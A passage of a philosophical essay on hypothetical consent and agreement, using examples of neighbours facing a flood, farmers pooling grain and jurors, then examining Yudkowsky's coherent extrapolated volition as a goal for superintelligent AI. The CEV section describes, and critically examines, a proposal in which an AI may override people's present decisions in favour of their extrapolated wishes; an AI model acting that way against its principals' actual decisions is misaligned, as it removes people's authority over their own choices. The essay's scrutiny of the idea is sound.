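Enoch applies his distinction to individuals and citizens, but does not ask whether an outsider can attribute a decision to a group like the neighbours. Extending the distinction to the neighbours helps explain what the engineer may and may not do.

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient because the patient would consent still may not record that the patient did consent. The patient wakes up with a repaired artery, but she has not promised anything or authorised any further operation. Now suppose the council gives free stone to residents who have decided to build a wall. The engineer leaves the gardens alone but, to get the stone, tells the council that the neighbours have made that decision. Her claim is false, and would be false even if the stone saved all three houses. If the council relies on it to assign Omar a day's work, it treats him as having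 accepted a duty that he never accepted.

The announcement also settles choices that belong to the neighbours, who might have preferred a ditch or wanted to start on Friday. Even Omar couldn't make these choices for all three unless the others had authorised him, and knowing more about the weather doesn't give the engineer that authority. She could truthfully tell the council that they would all want a wall if they knew about the flood. The council could reasonably send the stone on that basis and leave the neighbours to decide whether to use it.

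An outsider might go further by correcting a mistake in a decision people have actually made. Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have made a mistake in her score, and suggests that correcting it might respect her sovereignty, unless she is there insisting that it is right. Likewise, if the neighbours had written down a plan for a wall and ordered ten stones where they obviously meant a thousand, a builder who delivered a thousand would arguably be carrying out their decision. This reasoning does not extend to the engineer, who has no actual decision to correct.

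Nonalienation also raises the question of whether a group can have deep commitments of its own. Suppose five families run an orchard together and have agreed never to use pesticide on it. While they are all away, moths attack the trees, and a farmer next door can either spray the trees or hang traps. Most of the families spray their own roses and would happily let him spray any tree that was theirs alone. He still has a reason to use the traps, because spraying would go against something that matters to them as a group. He would miss this reason if he considered only what each family would accept on its own land. But that reason comes from an agreement the families actually made, whereas Ruth, Omar and Ines have no joint commitment about floods. The engineer can therefore respect only what each of them cares about.

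### What the members can demand of one another

An unconscious patient deals only with her doctor, whereas people in a group also have claims on one another. Suppose the cheapest place for the engineer's bank is right across Omar's vegetable beds. Omar would agree to this only if Ruth and Ines helped pay for replanting, and they would agree to help. The engineer cannot consider each owner separately, because what Omar would accept depends on what the others would do in return. She must find terms that all three would accept together. To this extent, she can learn something from a hypothetical agreement that she could not learn from three unrelated hypothetical consents.

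After the flood, Omar asks Ruth and Ines for the money. His request seems reasonable, but it would be reasonable even if nobody mentioned a hypothetical agreement, since all three houses stayed dry and only he lost his vegetables.

To find out whether hypothetical agreement adds anything, we need a case in which people would have agreed to something other than what is fair, like Dworkin's player who would have given in because he wanted a game. Suppose that Omar's house is the lowest of the three and that Ines drives a hard bargain. If they had negotiated, Omar would have agreed to pay for everything and to paint Ines's fence as well. Ines still can't demand that he paint it once the water has gone down. She could if he had actually agreed, at least on Gilbert's view, since she thinks that even coerced agreements oblige. But Omar, like the poker player, has no such obligation because nobody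 raised the subject. What the neighbours would have agreed to does not by itself give them claims on one another.

If the engineer sent Omar the whole bill on the grounds that he would have agreed to pay it, she would be penalising him for a weak bargaining position that Ines never exploited. Rawls rules out such advantages because he thinks an agreement can show what is fair only if people reach it under fair conditions. But virtual bargaining takes people's actual power into account. That is reasonable in a theory of how a gangster and his sidekick behave, but it is a poor justification for imposing the result on the sidekick.

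### Is hypothetical consent idle?

If the engineer has to appeal to fair terms, perhaps fairness justifies what she does and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing. David Hume made a similar complaint about Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* explains that, for Hume, we should keep our promises because doing so is useful to the public. But obeying the law is also useful to the public, so there is no need to base the duty to obey on a promise.

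Enoch states the objection as an argument, which runs as follows when applied to the unconscious patient who would accept a transfusion.

1. The doctor may give her the transfusion because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
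4. So the doctor may give her the transfusion because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Enoch accepts the argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility in water. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble. If any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, the best explanation of that effect is the substance's solubility, not its particular structure. Similarly, the patient might accept the transfusion because she fears death, because her family needs her or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, what matters is that she would consent, whatever her reason.

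The Christian Scientist's reasons for refusing treatment may also be reasons only for her. A doctor can hesitate to treat her because she would refuse and he ought to respect her autonomy, without believing in Christian Science himself.

A critic could answer that only the patient's deep commitments then matter. Enoch replies that treating people in line with these commitments is very close to treating them as they would consent to be treated, and that he doesn't much mind which description we use. He also tries to separate the two with the case of an unconscious Christian Scientist who is fully committed to his faith but who, if awake, would give in to temptation and ask for the transfusion. Enoch finds the case unclear, but suggests that it may differ both from the case of a believer who would stand firm and from that of a patient with no such faith. If so, both commitments and hypothetical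 consent matter. This is weak evidence, since it depends on an intuition he is unsure about. His comparison with solubility is more convincing, but it does not rule out the critic's view that hypothetical consent matters only as a way of respecting commitments the patient already has.

The encyclopedia also defends Rawls by comparing agreement in the original position to the rules of inference in a mathematical proof. The axioms provide the reasons for the conclusion, but the proof still needs the rules. Agreement similarly connects our convictions about fairness to principles of justice. This explains how an imaginary agreement could be useful without being a separate reason, but it doesn't show that we need such an agreement. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks the bargain behind the veil is unnecessary and distracts from the real justification, which is that people with a sense of justice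 could reasonably accept the principles.

Enoch thinks his own reply is plausible when the "if" clause supposes that a person is conscious or well informed. He thinks it is less plausible when the clause supposes that the person is rational, because we may then already be asking what good reasons he has. The engineer's defence is of the more plausible kind, since it supposes only that Ruth and Ines know about the flood. Ruth would then agree to the bank of earth to save her piano, and Ines because her father can't manage the stairs, but the engineer doesn't need to know their reasons as long as each would agree.

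The defence is much weaker if Omar's house stands on a rise and he would agree only if he were kinder. The engineer would then in effect be telling him that he ought to care about his neighbours. Perhaps he ought to, and perhaps it is right to put mud on one man's lawn to save two other people's homes. But then she should defend herself by pointing to the two homes, because telling Omar that a kinder man would have agreed adds nothing.

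## What full information does to an agreement

Ruth and Ines would agree to the bank of earth as soon as they heard about the flood. But knowing more can also make people less ready to agree. Sometimes people agree only because none of them knows a particular fact, and once they learn it, they no longer have any reason to agree.

### Two farmers and one harvest

Two farmers work neighbouring valleys. This summer, rain will fall in only one valley, and each is equally likely to get it. The farmer there will harvest 100 sacks of grain, and the other will harvest none. The grain does not keep, and neither farmer has anything else to trade.

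Suppose that the utility of grain to each farmer, meaning how much it is worth to him, is the square root of the number of sacks he consumes. The first sacks then matter most, since going from 0 to 25 adds as much utility as going from 25 to 100. On his own, each farmer has an expected utility of:

½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5

If they agree to pool the harvest, each is certain to get 50 sacks, and √50 is about 7.07. So both agree.

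Now suppose both farmers learn which valley will get the rain before they have agreed to anything. If the lucky farmer cares only about his own grain, he refuses to pool, because he gets 10 by keeping everything and 7.07 by pooling. The unlucky farmer would accept any share but can offer nothing in return. Both are as rational and kind as they were before, but knowing the facts prevents an agreement they would have made in ignorance.

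If the farmers sign before anyone publishes the forecast, each has 50 sacks. If the forecast comes first, each is back to an expected utility of 5, which is what 25 sacks for certain would give him. So each would give up as many as 25 of his 50 sacks to keep the forecast secret until they had signed.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, reaches the same conclusion about a market in which people trade claims to next year's corn. Some hold claims that pay out in good weather, and others claims that pay out in bad weather. If they are averse to risk, they would rather not hear a forecast before they trade, and would together pay someone who knew the weather to keep quiet. The forecast exposes each person to the risk that news will make their claims worthless before they can exchange any of them, and it doesn't change how much corn there will be.

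In a simpler example, Hirshleifer supposes that everyone has a claim to 200 units of corn in a good year and 80 in a bad one. He asks how much the community should pay to learn which kind of year is coming, and answers "None at all!" Prices would change, but everyone would end up with the corn they already had a claim to. Yet one person who secretly learned that the year would be good could profit, entirely at other people's expense. She could sell her claim to the 80 units, which only she knew to be worthless, and use the money to buy a claim to another 133 units in the good year.

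The wall is different because the neighbours can use the warning to prevent damage. Hirshleifer also allows for cases where people can act on information. If they can give up a little corn now to increase the harvest in either a good year or a bad year, but not both, a public forecast helps them all choose correctly. He adds that they must weigh this benefit against the risk that the news will make some of them poorer.

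Both effects can occur together. Suppose that the flood will reach only one of the three houses, that it takes three people to protect it, and that each neighbour cares only about their own house. If they know that one house will flood but not which, all three will agree to protect whichever it turns out to be. If they know from the start that it is Ines's house, Ruth will catch her train and Omar will go fishing instead of helping. The neighbours need some information to have a reason to agree, but full information removes that reason for Ruth and Omar.

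The timing of the information also matters. If the farmers sign in spring and the forecast comes in summer, the lucky farmer still owes 50 sacks. On Gilbert's view, he cannot withdraw alone, however much he regrets signing. The farmers therefore share an actual intention to pool their harvest, although they would not have agreed to it with full information. If an agent managed their grain according to what they would agree to with full information, the agent would cancel the pool as soon as the rain fell, when the unlucky farmer needed it.

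Full information does not always prevent people from sharing risks. Suppose both farmers know that the rain will fall in one valley this year and in the other next year. Over the two years, each gets a utility of 10 alone and about 14.14 by pooling. Both would sign, as long as each could rely on the other to share in the year he got the rain. Each knows everything and still gains, just as each neighbour gains from the wall when all three houses are in danger.

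No fact matters more to either farmer's decision than the forecast, so someone who wants to save the one-year pool can't dismiss it as irrelevant. Leaving it out might still be fair, and Rawls hides similar facts behind his veil of ignorance for that reason. But the farmers would then be agreeing without full information, and whoever chose what to hide from them would have to defend that choice.

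### The jury and the conditional fallacy

Requiring full information also creates a problem when a group intends to find something out. Suppose twelve jurors go to the jury room intending to work out together whether a driver accused of stealing a van did it. If every juror knew all the relevant facts, including who took the van, they might still agree to sign a verdict form because the court requires one, but they would have no reason to go through the evidence together. So if people shared only the intentions they would agree to form with full information, the actual jurors would not share the intention to work out whether he did it, which they plainly do.

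This is an example of what Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, calls the conditional fallacy. A theory commits it by explaining what a thing is like now in terms of what would happen to it in certain circumstances, when those circumstances might change the thing. Shope finds the fallacy in several theories of knowledge and in Rawls's definition of "good". Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, illustrates it with a shy chameleon that is green when alone but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. If being red meant that a thing would look red to a normal observer in good light, the chameleon would be red even while it was green and unseen.

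Full information changes the jurors in a similar way, because their ignorance was their reason for deliberating. A post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author gives a one-person example. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not look it up because she would already know.

The fallacy can also make an act look better than it is. If the driver is guilty, fully informed jurors might agree to write "guilty" in the first minute and go home, but actual jurors who did that would be convicting a man without considering the evidence. Suikkanen describes a squash player who would lose his temper and hit his opponent if he tried to shake hands after a defeat. A perfectly rational version of him would want to shake hands and could do so safely, but it doesn't follow that the actual player should try.

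If we told the jurors everything except whether the driver took the van, they could work that out at once from where he was at midnight, whose fingerprints were on the wheel and which witnesses had lied. To leave them a real question to discuss, we would have to withhold those facts too, and they would then know little more than the actual jurors do.

Theories built on hypothetical agreement face this problem even when nobody is trying to find anything out. Nicholas Southwood holds that an act is wrong if we would agree to live by a common code that forbids it, supposing that we were all perfectly rational in deliberating together. Suikkanen objects that such people would never settle disagreements by coercion and would all know this. They would have no use for a rule against it, so they wouldn't bother to learn one. Southwood's theory therefore seems to imply that coercion isn't wrong for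 us, even though we need the rule much more than they do.

Southwood replies that people also adopt moral rules to express what they value. Even if nobody ever committed rape, a rule against it would convey something about the status of women. Suikkanen thinks this probably avoids the fallacy, but he doubts we can know what ideal people would want to express without relying on our own moral commitments. If he is right, the imagined agreement contributes less to the answer than it first seems to.

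### Agreeing, but to what?

Even when fully informed people would agree to something, the facts may not settle the terms. Ada and Bruno can share a tonne of grain if they agree on how to divide it. If they don't, it will rot and both will get nothing. Ada is a merchant who can sell every kilo at the same price, so a share *x* is worth *x* to her. Bruno will feed his family with the rest. The first sacks matter most to him, so his share is worth √(1 − *x*). Both know all this.

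The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, *x*√(1 − *x*). The same division maximises the square of that product, *x*²(1 − *x*), which is easier to work with. At the maximum, its slope is zero:

2*x* − 3*x*² = 0

*x* = 2/3

Ada therefore receives two-thirds of the grain and Bruno receives one-third.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule. It compares what each party gains with the most that he or she could have gained, and gives both the same fraction. Ada could gain at most 1, by taking everything, and so could Bruno. The rule therefore requires:

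*x* = √(1 − *x*)

*x*² + *x* − 1 = 0

*x* = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618

Ada now gets about 62% of the grain and Bruno about 38%. Both rules give Ada the larger share because a quarter of the grain already gives Bruno half the value he would get from the whole tonne.

The two rules differ over which facts should affect a bargain. Suppose Ada's cart can carry only 70% of the grain. The Nash solution still gives her two-thirds, because that division is still possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on the most she could gain, which has fallen to 0.7, so *x*/0.7 must equal √(1 − *x*), and her share drops to about 50%. Each answer has something in its favor, because the cart still allows the original division but reduces the most Ada could hope for. Ada and Bruno could know exactly how much the cart holds and still not know which rule to use.

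Their alternatives to a deal matter as well. Suppose another farmer will give Ada 0.4 tonnes if she and Bruno fail to agree. The Nash solution now maximises (*x* − 0.4)√(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.8. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the most that Ada can gain is 0.6, and Bruno does best when he leaves her only the 0.4 she could get elsewhere. The rule therefore requires:

(*x* − 0.4)/0.6 = √(1 − *x*)/√0.6

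*x* ≈ 0.771

| What Ada gets without a deal | Ada's share, Nash | Ada's share, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.771 |

On either rule, Bruno loses two-fifths of his share, and his family eats less, because of an offer that Ada never takes up. If neither of them had heard about the offer, it would not have affected an actual negotiation. It affects the hypothetical agreement because we ask what they would agree to with full information.

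It can be true that Ada and Bruno would agree on some division even though there is no particular division they would agree on. If we put the real Ada and Bruno in a room, they would probably settle on a figure, as a defender of hypothetical agreement might point out, but the figure might depend on who spoke first, how long they had and which of them was more stubborn. Someone who adds these details to the "if" clause is describing one particular negotiation, and other negotiations would be just as consistent with full information.

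This need not stop people from sharing an intention, since Bratman allows them to bargain over the details later. Ada and Bruno could share an intention to divide the grain, and then talk until they had settled how much each would get. But someone who divides it for them while they are away, on the grounds that they would have agreed, has to decide how many sacks Ada gets.

### Would informed people want what is good for them?

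Ada's preferences stay the same however much she learns about carts and offers. But learning can also change what a person wants, and many philosophers think the change is for the better. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton all defended full-information accounts of a person's good, which hold that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her options. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they would be miserable together. He also imagines someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. In both cases, informed desires seem a better guide to the person's good than actual ones.

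In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) nevertheless argued that the approach is unworkable. The LessWrong post sets out four of his objections. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible informed selves, whose advice may conflict. Following only one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh their views against one another.

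Two more objections concern how anyone could become fully informed. Sobel thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, but that living one life can bias a person's judgment of another. Perhaps she could live the lives in turn, forget each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike living it, so she might still judge it badly. She might also go mad. Finally, Sobel suggests that someone perfected in this way might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that that self would be better off dead.

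Sobel's underlying worry is that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Murphy compares this worry to the complaint that the people in Rawls's original position are too abstract to make real decisions.

Rosati (1995) calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and asks whether we can evaluate our options from outside the lives they offer us. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, says Rosati has two main objections.

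Her first objection is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand fully how this hurts them. But if the woman herself has none, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, notes that people find it attractive to tie someone's good to her own motives partly because it is hard to see why she should otherwise take an interest in it.

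Rosati also doubts that an Ideal Advisor is possible. The woman might choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity to them. Each life takes a different kind of person to appreciate it fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

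Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that an Ideal Advisor is hard to imagine. He adds that both objections apply to knowing everything about one's options, and that Rosati might accept an account that requires only what a person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu gives Rosati a different reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, arguing that a full-information account can count people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their motives. These ideals may conflict with their other motives.

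Rosati's first objection also applies to the neighbours. If Omar's house stands on a rise, full information includes what it would be like for Ines to lose hers. If he can understand that only by feeling some of it himself, then fully informing him also makes him kinder, which seemed a much more drastic change than telling him about the weather. The resulting agreement may then depend on feelings that the actual Omar lacks. Sobel's first objection also becomes more serious with three people. Omar's informed self on Wednesday might agree to build a wall, while his informed self on Thursday, after the quarrel with Ines, might refuse. Unless the hypothetical agreement specifies a date for each person, there may be no answer to whether they would agree.

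### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch raises a different problem in his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", which Sobel's later article summarises. He asks why, if a person's desires make things good for her, we should consult the desires she would have with full information rather than the ones she has.

Enoch compares improving people's information with putting a new battery in a watch. The new battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and a new battery would not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, improving people's information seems to make sense if their desires help them discover what is good for them, but many of the philosophers who appeal to informed desires think those desires *make* things good.

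Another reason for idealising is that informed desires give more plausible answers than actual ones, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more support than that. Idealising also fits the way people try to imagine their options fully before they trust their desires, but he thinks they do so because they assume there is an independent truth to find. He concedes that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position, and Sobel points out that many defenders of informed desires have proposed this.

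Sobel also offers a rationale that he thinks Enoch missed. We give people information so that they know what an option would really be like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream you like best might have you clear the taste of toothpaste from your mouth before you taste any. You can then respond to the flavours themselves, and your liking still settles which one is your favourite. Enoch replies in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains.

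Sobel's rationale is persuasive for one person choosing an ice cream, but it doesn't carry over easily to agreements. The lucky farmer learns from the forecast what he would lose by joining the pool, and he is right that refusing is good for him. The unlucky farmer is equally right to want the pool. Full information has improved both men's judgement of their own interests, but it has also left them without an agreement that each had excellent reason to make before the forecast.

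Enoch's question also applies to hypothetical agreements. If informed neighbours would agree to a wall because it is the best plan, their agreement is evidence of the plan's merit. If their agreement is instead supposed to make the plan *theirs*, it is unclear why a hypothetical agreement would do this better than an actual one, or why it would do it at all when they have made no actual agreement.

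### Advice from informed selves

The best-known repair is to ask what the informed person would want for his actual self, rather than for himself. On Railton's version, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he considered his present situation with full information and without mistakes in reasoning. The informed film-goer doesn't want to look up the time for herself, but she can want her actual self to look it up. Michael Smith treats the squash player similarly. The informed player knows that his actual self would hit his opponent, so he advises that self to leave without shaking hands. Because the advice is about the actual situation, idealising the adviser doesn't change the situation he is judging.

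Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self cannot want a person to want something that would be irrational for him to want, so what it can reasonably want for him is limited by what it could reliably tell him. A juror's informed self, for example, might know that the driver is guilty. If she could tell the actual juror everything she knows, the juror would not need to deliberate. Otherwise, she should want the juror to weigh the evidence, since it would be irrational for the juror to convict based on facts the juror doesn't have.

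This repair works well for each juror. All twelve informed selves might advise going through the evidence with the others. But twelve people who each receive good advice have not thereby agreed to anything, and in other cases the advice conflicts. The lucky farmer's informed self tells him to stay out of the pool, while the unlucky farmer's tells him to join it. Both pieces of advice are sound, so the repair brings the farmers no closer to an agreement.

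Southwood considered a version of his theory in which, roughly, the advisers negotiate and agree on what the actual people should do. He rejected it as incoherent, and Suikkanen thinks he was right to. The idealised people can agree on how they themselves will live, but only the actual people can agree on how the actual people will live. This difficulty is more serious for a group than for an individual. The squash player's adviser only has to want something for him. To supply a shared intention, the neighbours' advisers would have to settle what Ruth, Omar and Ines will do, and nobody has given them the authority to do that.

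Southwood later suggested that the ideal people could decide together how they themselves would live if they were in our imperfect circumstances. Informed jurors could then decide that if they did not know who took the van, they would examine the evidence together, which is the right plan for the jury. Southwood gave up the idea as a theory of wrongness because of a problem about charity. Most rich people give very little, so rules for our circumstances might require too little of ideal people living among others who all do their share. Suikkanen thinks such rules would require too much of them, since each of us should give vastly more when so many others give almost nothing.

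That problem matters less here, because nobody needs to know how ideal jurors should behave. But the conditional decision belongs to the ideal jurors, not the actual ones, just as the conditional intention to help with the wall was Omar's, not Ines's.

The LessWrong post suggests combining advisers who disagree by simulating many versions of one person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a parliament. This procedure can reach a result from Sobel's many voices without requiring any of them to live every life and forget it. The post presents the parliament as a way to estimate what a person values, so the parliament can tolerate some error. The post acknowledges that the choice of members matters, since if most of the possible versions had gone mad, picking members at random might produce a "vote by the mad".

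A parliament for the three neighbours would have the same difficulty. Someone would also have to decide how many seats each neighbour had, how the members voted and what happened if a trade fell through. As with Ada and Bruno, different rules could produce different bargains from the same facts. Unlike Pettit's colleagues at the airport, Ruth, Omar and Ines have not adopted any such rules.

Norlin's more modest kind of information is easier to apply to a group. We could ask what the neighbours would agree to if they had heard the official's warning, without considering the other lives they might have led. Their advisers would then simply tell them that a flood is coming on Sunday and that a wall would keep it out. Even if all three received this excellent advice on Friday night, they would still have to ask one another whether to take it.

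## Coherent extrapolated volition and the will of humanity

The neighbours could ignore their advisers. An AI built on coherent extrapolated volition would carry out the advice itself.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines programmers who are about to switch on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He thinks it is harder to make such an AI keep to a goal without wiping out humanity than to choose a good goal, but programmers who managed the harder task would still have to choose a goal.

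Yudkowsky thinks a short list of moral principles would be inadequate. People care about hundreds of things, so an AI that followed ten principles would ignore the rest, and might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. The programmers might also have the wrong principles. He imagines members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and sincerely don't want to ruin the future. Neither he nor they would advise the other side to give the AI its present values, but each could advise the other to build an AI that acts on what everyone in the world would want if they were wiser.

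### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is to take box A but his *volition* is to take box B, so anyone who hands him box A isn't helping him. In this sense, Ruth's volition on Friday night is to build a wall. But Yudkowsky explains that "Fred wants box B" is short for a claim about what a better-informed Fred would choose. Fred has not settled on box B, just as Ruth has not settled on a wall.

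Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. His answer might depend on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise the person who gave it. Still, today's Fred has wishes that bear on the question. He wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

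### What each clause adds

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Further clauses of the definition specify what an AI should do when people's wishes differ, and how to decide which of their wishes to count.

If Fred *knew more*, he would ask for box B. The next clause, *thought faster*, also covers thinking more intelligently. Suppose you plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought you would find and prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The AI should act on the preference you would have after that week.

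The clause *were more the people we wished we were* changes people's motives as well as their beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve hurting people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to be free of it one day. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The clause partly answers an earlier worry about Omar, who would help his neighbours only if he were kinder. If the actual Omar wishes he were kinder, an agreement that depends on his kindness has some basis in what he wants now. Otherwise, the clause gives the AI no reason to imagine him kinder.

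Omar might still change under the clause *had grown up farther together*. Yudkowsky wants the AI to estimate how people would influence one another, including how they would make one another nicer, rather than imagine what each would become in isolation. Omar might learn kindness from Ines, or he might fall out with her permanently.

The AI should act *where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges*. If humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open. It should also act only *where our wishes cohere rather than interfere*. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

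Finally, the AI should extrapolate and interpret people's wishes as they would wish it to. If Fred would not want a particular desire to count, the AI leaves it out. It could replace the whole procedure if people would want a different one. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what people want to do next.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names two ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't.

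*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree with it once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible. Fred's volition not to kill Steve is at a medium distance.

Yudkowsky thinks people who help one another should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance, because we are bad at extrapolating and too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thinks an AI needs different precautions, and he lets it extrapolate further. That is reasonable if Fred's refusal matters only because his friends may have misjudged him, since a superintelligence would misjudge him less often.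 But if his refusal also matters because the decision is Fred's to make, as Enoch thinks the decision about salt is his own, better predictions do not remove the objection.

### Strong agreement without strong disagreement

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions. Those volitions must have little spread or muddle on the matter, and strong disagreement must not counter the agreement. Coherence increases when more people agree, when they care more, and when their views are more settled.

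Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier for people's extrapolated selves to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. If our very distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

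He concedes that humanity may want nothing coherent. In that case, the programmers should not force an answer by quietly substituting a different question. They could try a few plausible ways of defining what humanity wants, such as extrapolating further, but if these failed, the AI should stop.

Yudkowsky is hopeful, partly because he thinks hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. He also expects knowledge to increase agreement by resolving disputes about facts. It often will, but knowing the forecast would have stopped the two farmers from agreeing to pool their harvest.

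Two days after finishing the essay, Yudkowsky added that these rules might make it too hard to replace a bad starting procedure. He now saw them mainly as rules for a society people might choose to live in, and he was no longer sure the initial dynamic should include them.

### What actual people may do

Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the AI before they set it irrevocably in motion, but not edit the result. If they disliked the outcome, he would let them try perhaps two other starting procedures. More attempts than that would mean they were looking for an answer that suited them.

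They might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky is unsure whether the AI would need this check, because even a good future would shock us. Many American abolitionists of 1800 would have welcomed the end of slavery but recoiled from interracial marriage, and they might have vetoed the year 2000 if they had been able to.

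Everyone else has less direct control at first. The AI gives people's present decisions some weight when it extrapolates their volitions, but it may override a decision they would later regret with horror. As people become wiser, their decisions and volitions should come to match, and Yudkowsky thinks they could then govern by direct vote. The AI should shut down if people would not want it to act on their extrapolated volitions at all.

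He considers letting the AI serve each person's own volition instead. But the programmers would then have to decide, permanently, who counts as a person and how people's wishes interact. A six-month-old baby, for example, may have no wish to become an adult. A collective procedure could later give everyone independence, but he thinks an individual procedure could never create a collective one.

### How people describe CEV now

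Yudkowsky later restated the proposal in an online encyclopedia entry, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The AI should do what most people now alive would want if they knew what it knows, could consider all the arguments, knew themselves better, and had more self-control. It should act only to the extent that their wishes would predictably agree. For example, if people all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. He also says that CEV is too difficult a goal for the first AI of this kind.

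LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry updated in April 2026, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" describes the parts of an extrapolated volition that the AI should act on, and does not mean that the whole volition will be coherent. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their book about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that the AI could look for shared principles to fall back on where people's moral disagreements are truly fundamental. They still like the proposal, but they consider the subject a distraction while nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal.

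### A shared intention or separate wishes?

Yudkowsky often writes as if CEV would discover what humanity wants. In a June 2004 mailing-list post, he goes further. He thinks that starting an AI that works correctly puts an approximation of the collective volition into effect, and he says that this volition is not something outside the AI that the AI tries to satisfy.

Suppose nearly everyone alive would agree to close every coal mine if they were wiser. A miner who has just bought a house beside the pit has not planned inconsistently, because this agreement plays no part in his plans. His neighbours cannot rebuke him for breaking the agreement when he goes to work. If he changed so much that he would no longer agree, he would not need anyone to release him from it. The wish to close the mines belongs to a wiser version of him, whom he might not recognise.

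Billions of people also cannot have common knowledge of an extrapolation that nobody has seen. Yudkowsky does not even want the AI to show people its reasoning, because he thinks they should work out their own philosophies. The AI could announce its conclusion to the whole world, as the official announced the neighbours' hypothetical agreement in the road, but the miners would still have to decide what to do about it.

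So CEV fails all five tests for a shared intention. Yudkowsky accepts that perhaps no individual will have intended the particular things the AI does. He says that the programmers and their donors would intend the AI to solve humanity's problems, and since they are human, he calls this humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". But three people from Leeds can intend to climb a mountain together without Leeds intending it, and likewise what the programmers and donors intend need not be what humanity intends.

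Yudkowsky's definition of coherence fits a convergence of separate wishes much better. Many people can have the same wish without having it together, just as two people can each have a quarter. The imagined people who "grow up together" might well form shared intentions with one another, but those intentions would not be ours. Yudkowsky also expects the AI to look for something good enough across a range of possible wishes, which he says may not be anyone's best decision.

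The convergence might instead be evidence of what is good for people. In Yudkowsky's related moral theory, a person who calls something right is talking about what her own extrapolated volition would favour. If he is correct, wide agreement on a plan among extrapolated volitions is evidence that many people would be correct to call it right in this sense. But he denies that CEV has any moral authority, and says he would have no obligation to change his mind if it did something he disagreed with.

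### Ninety per cent agreement on a contradiction

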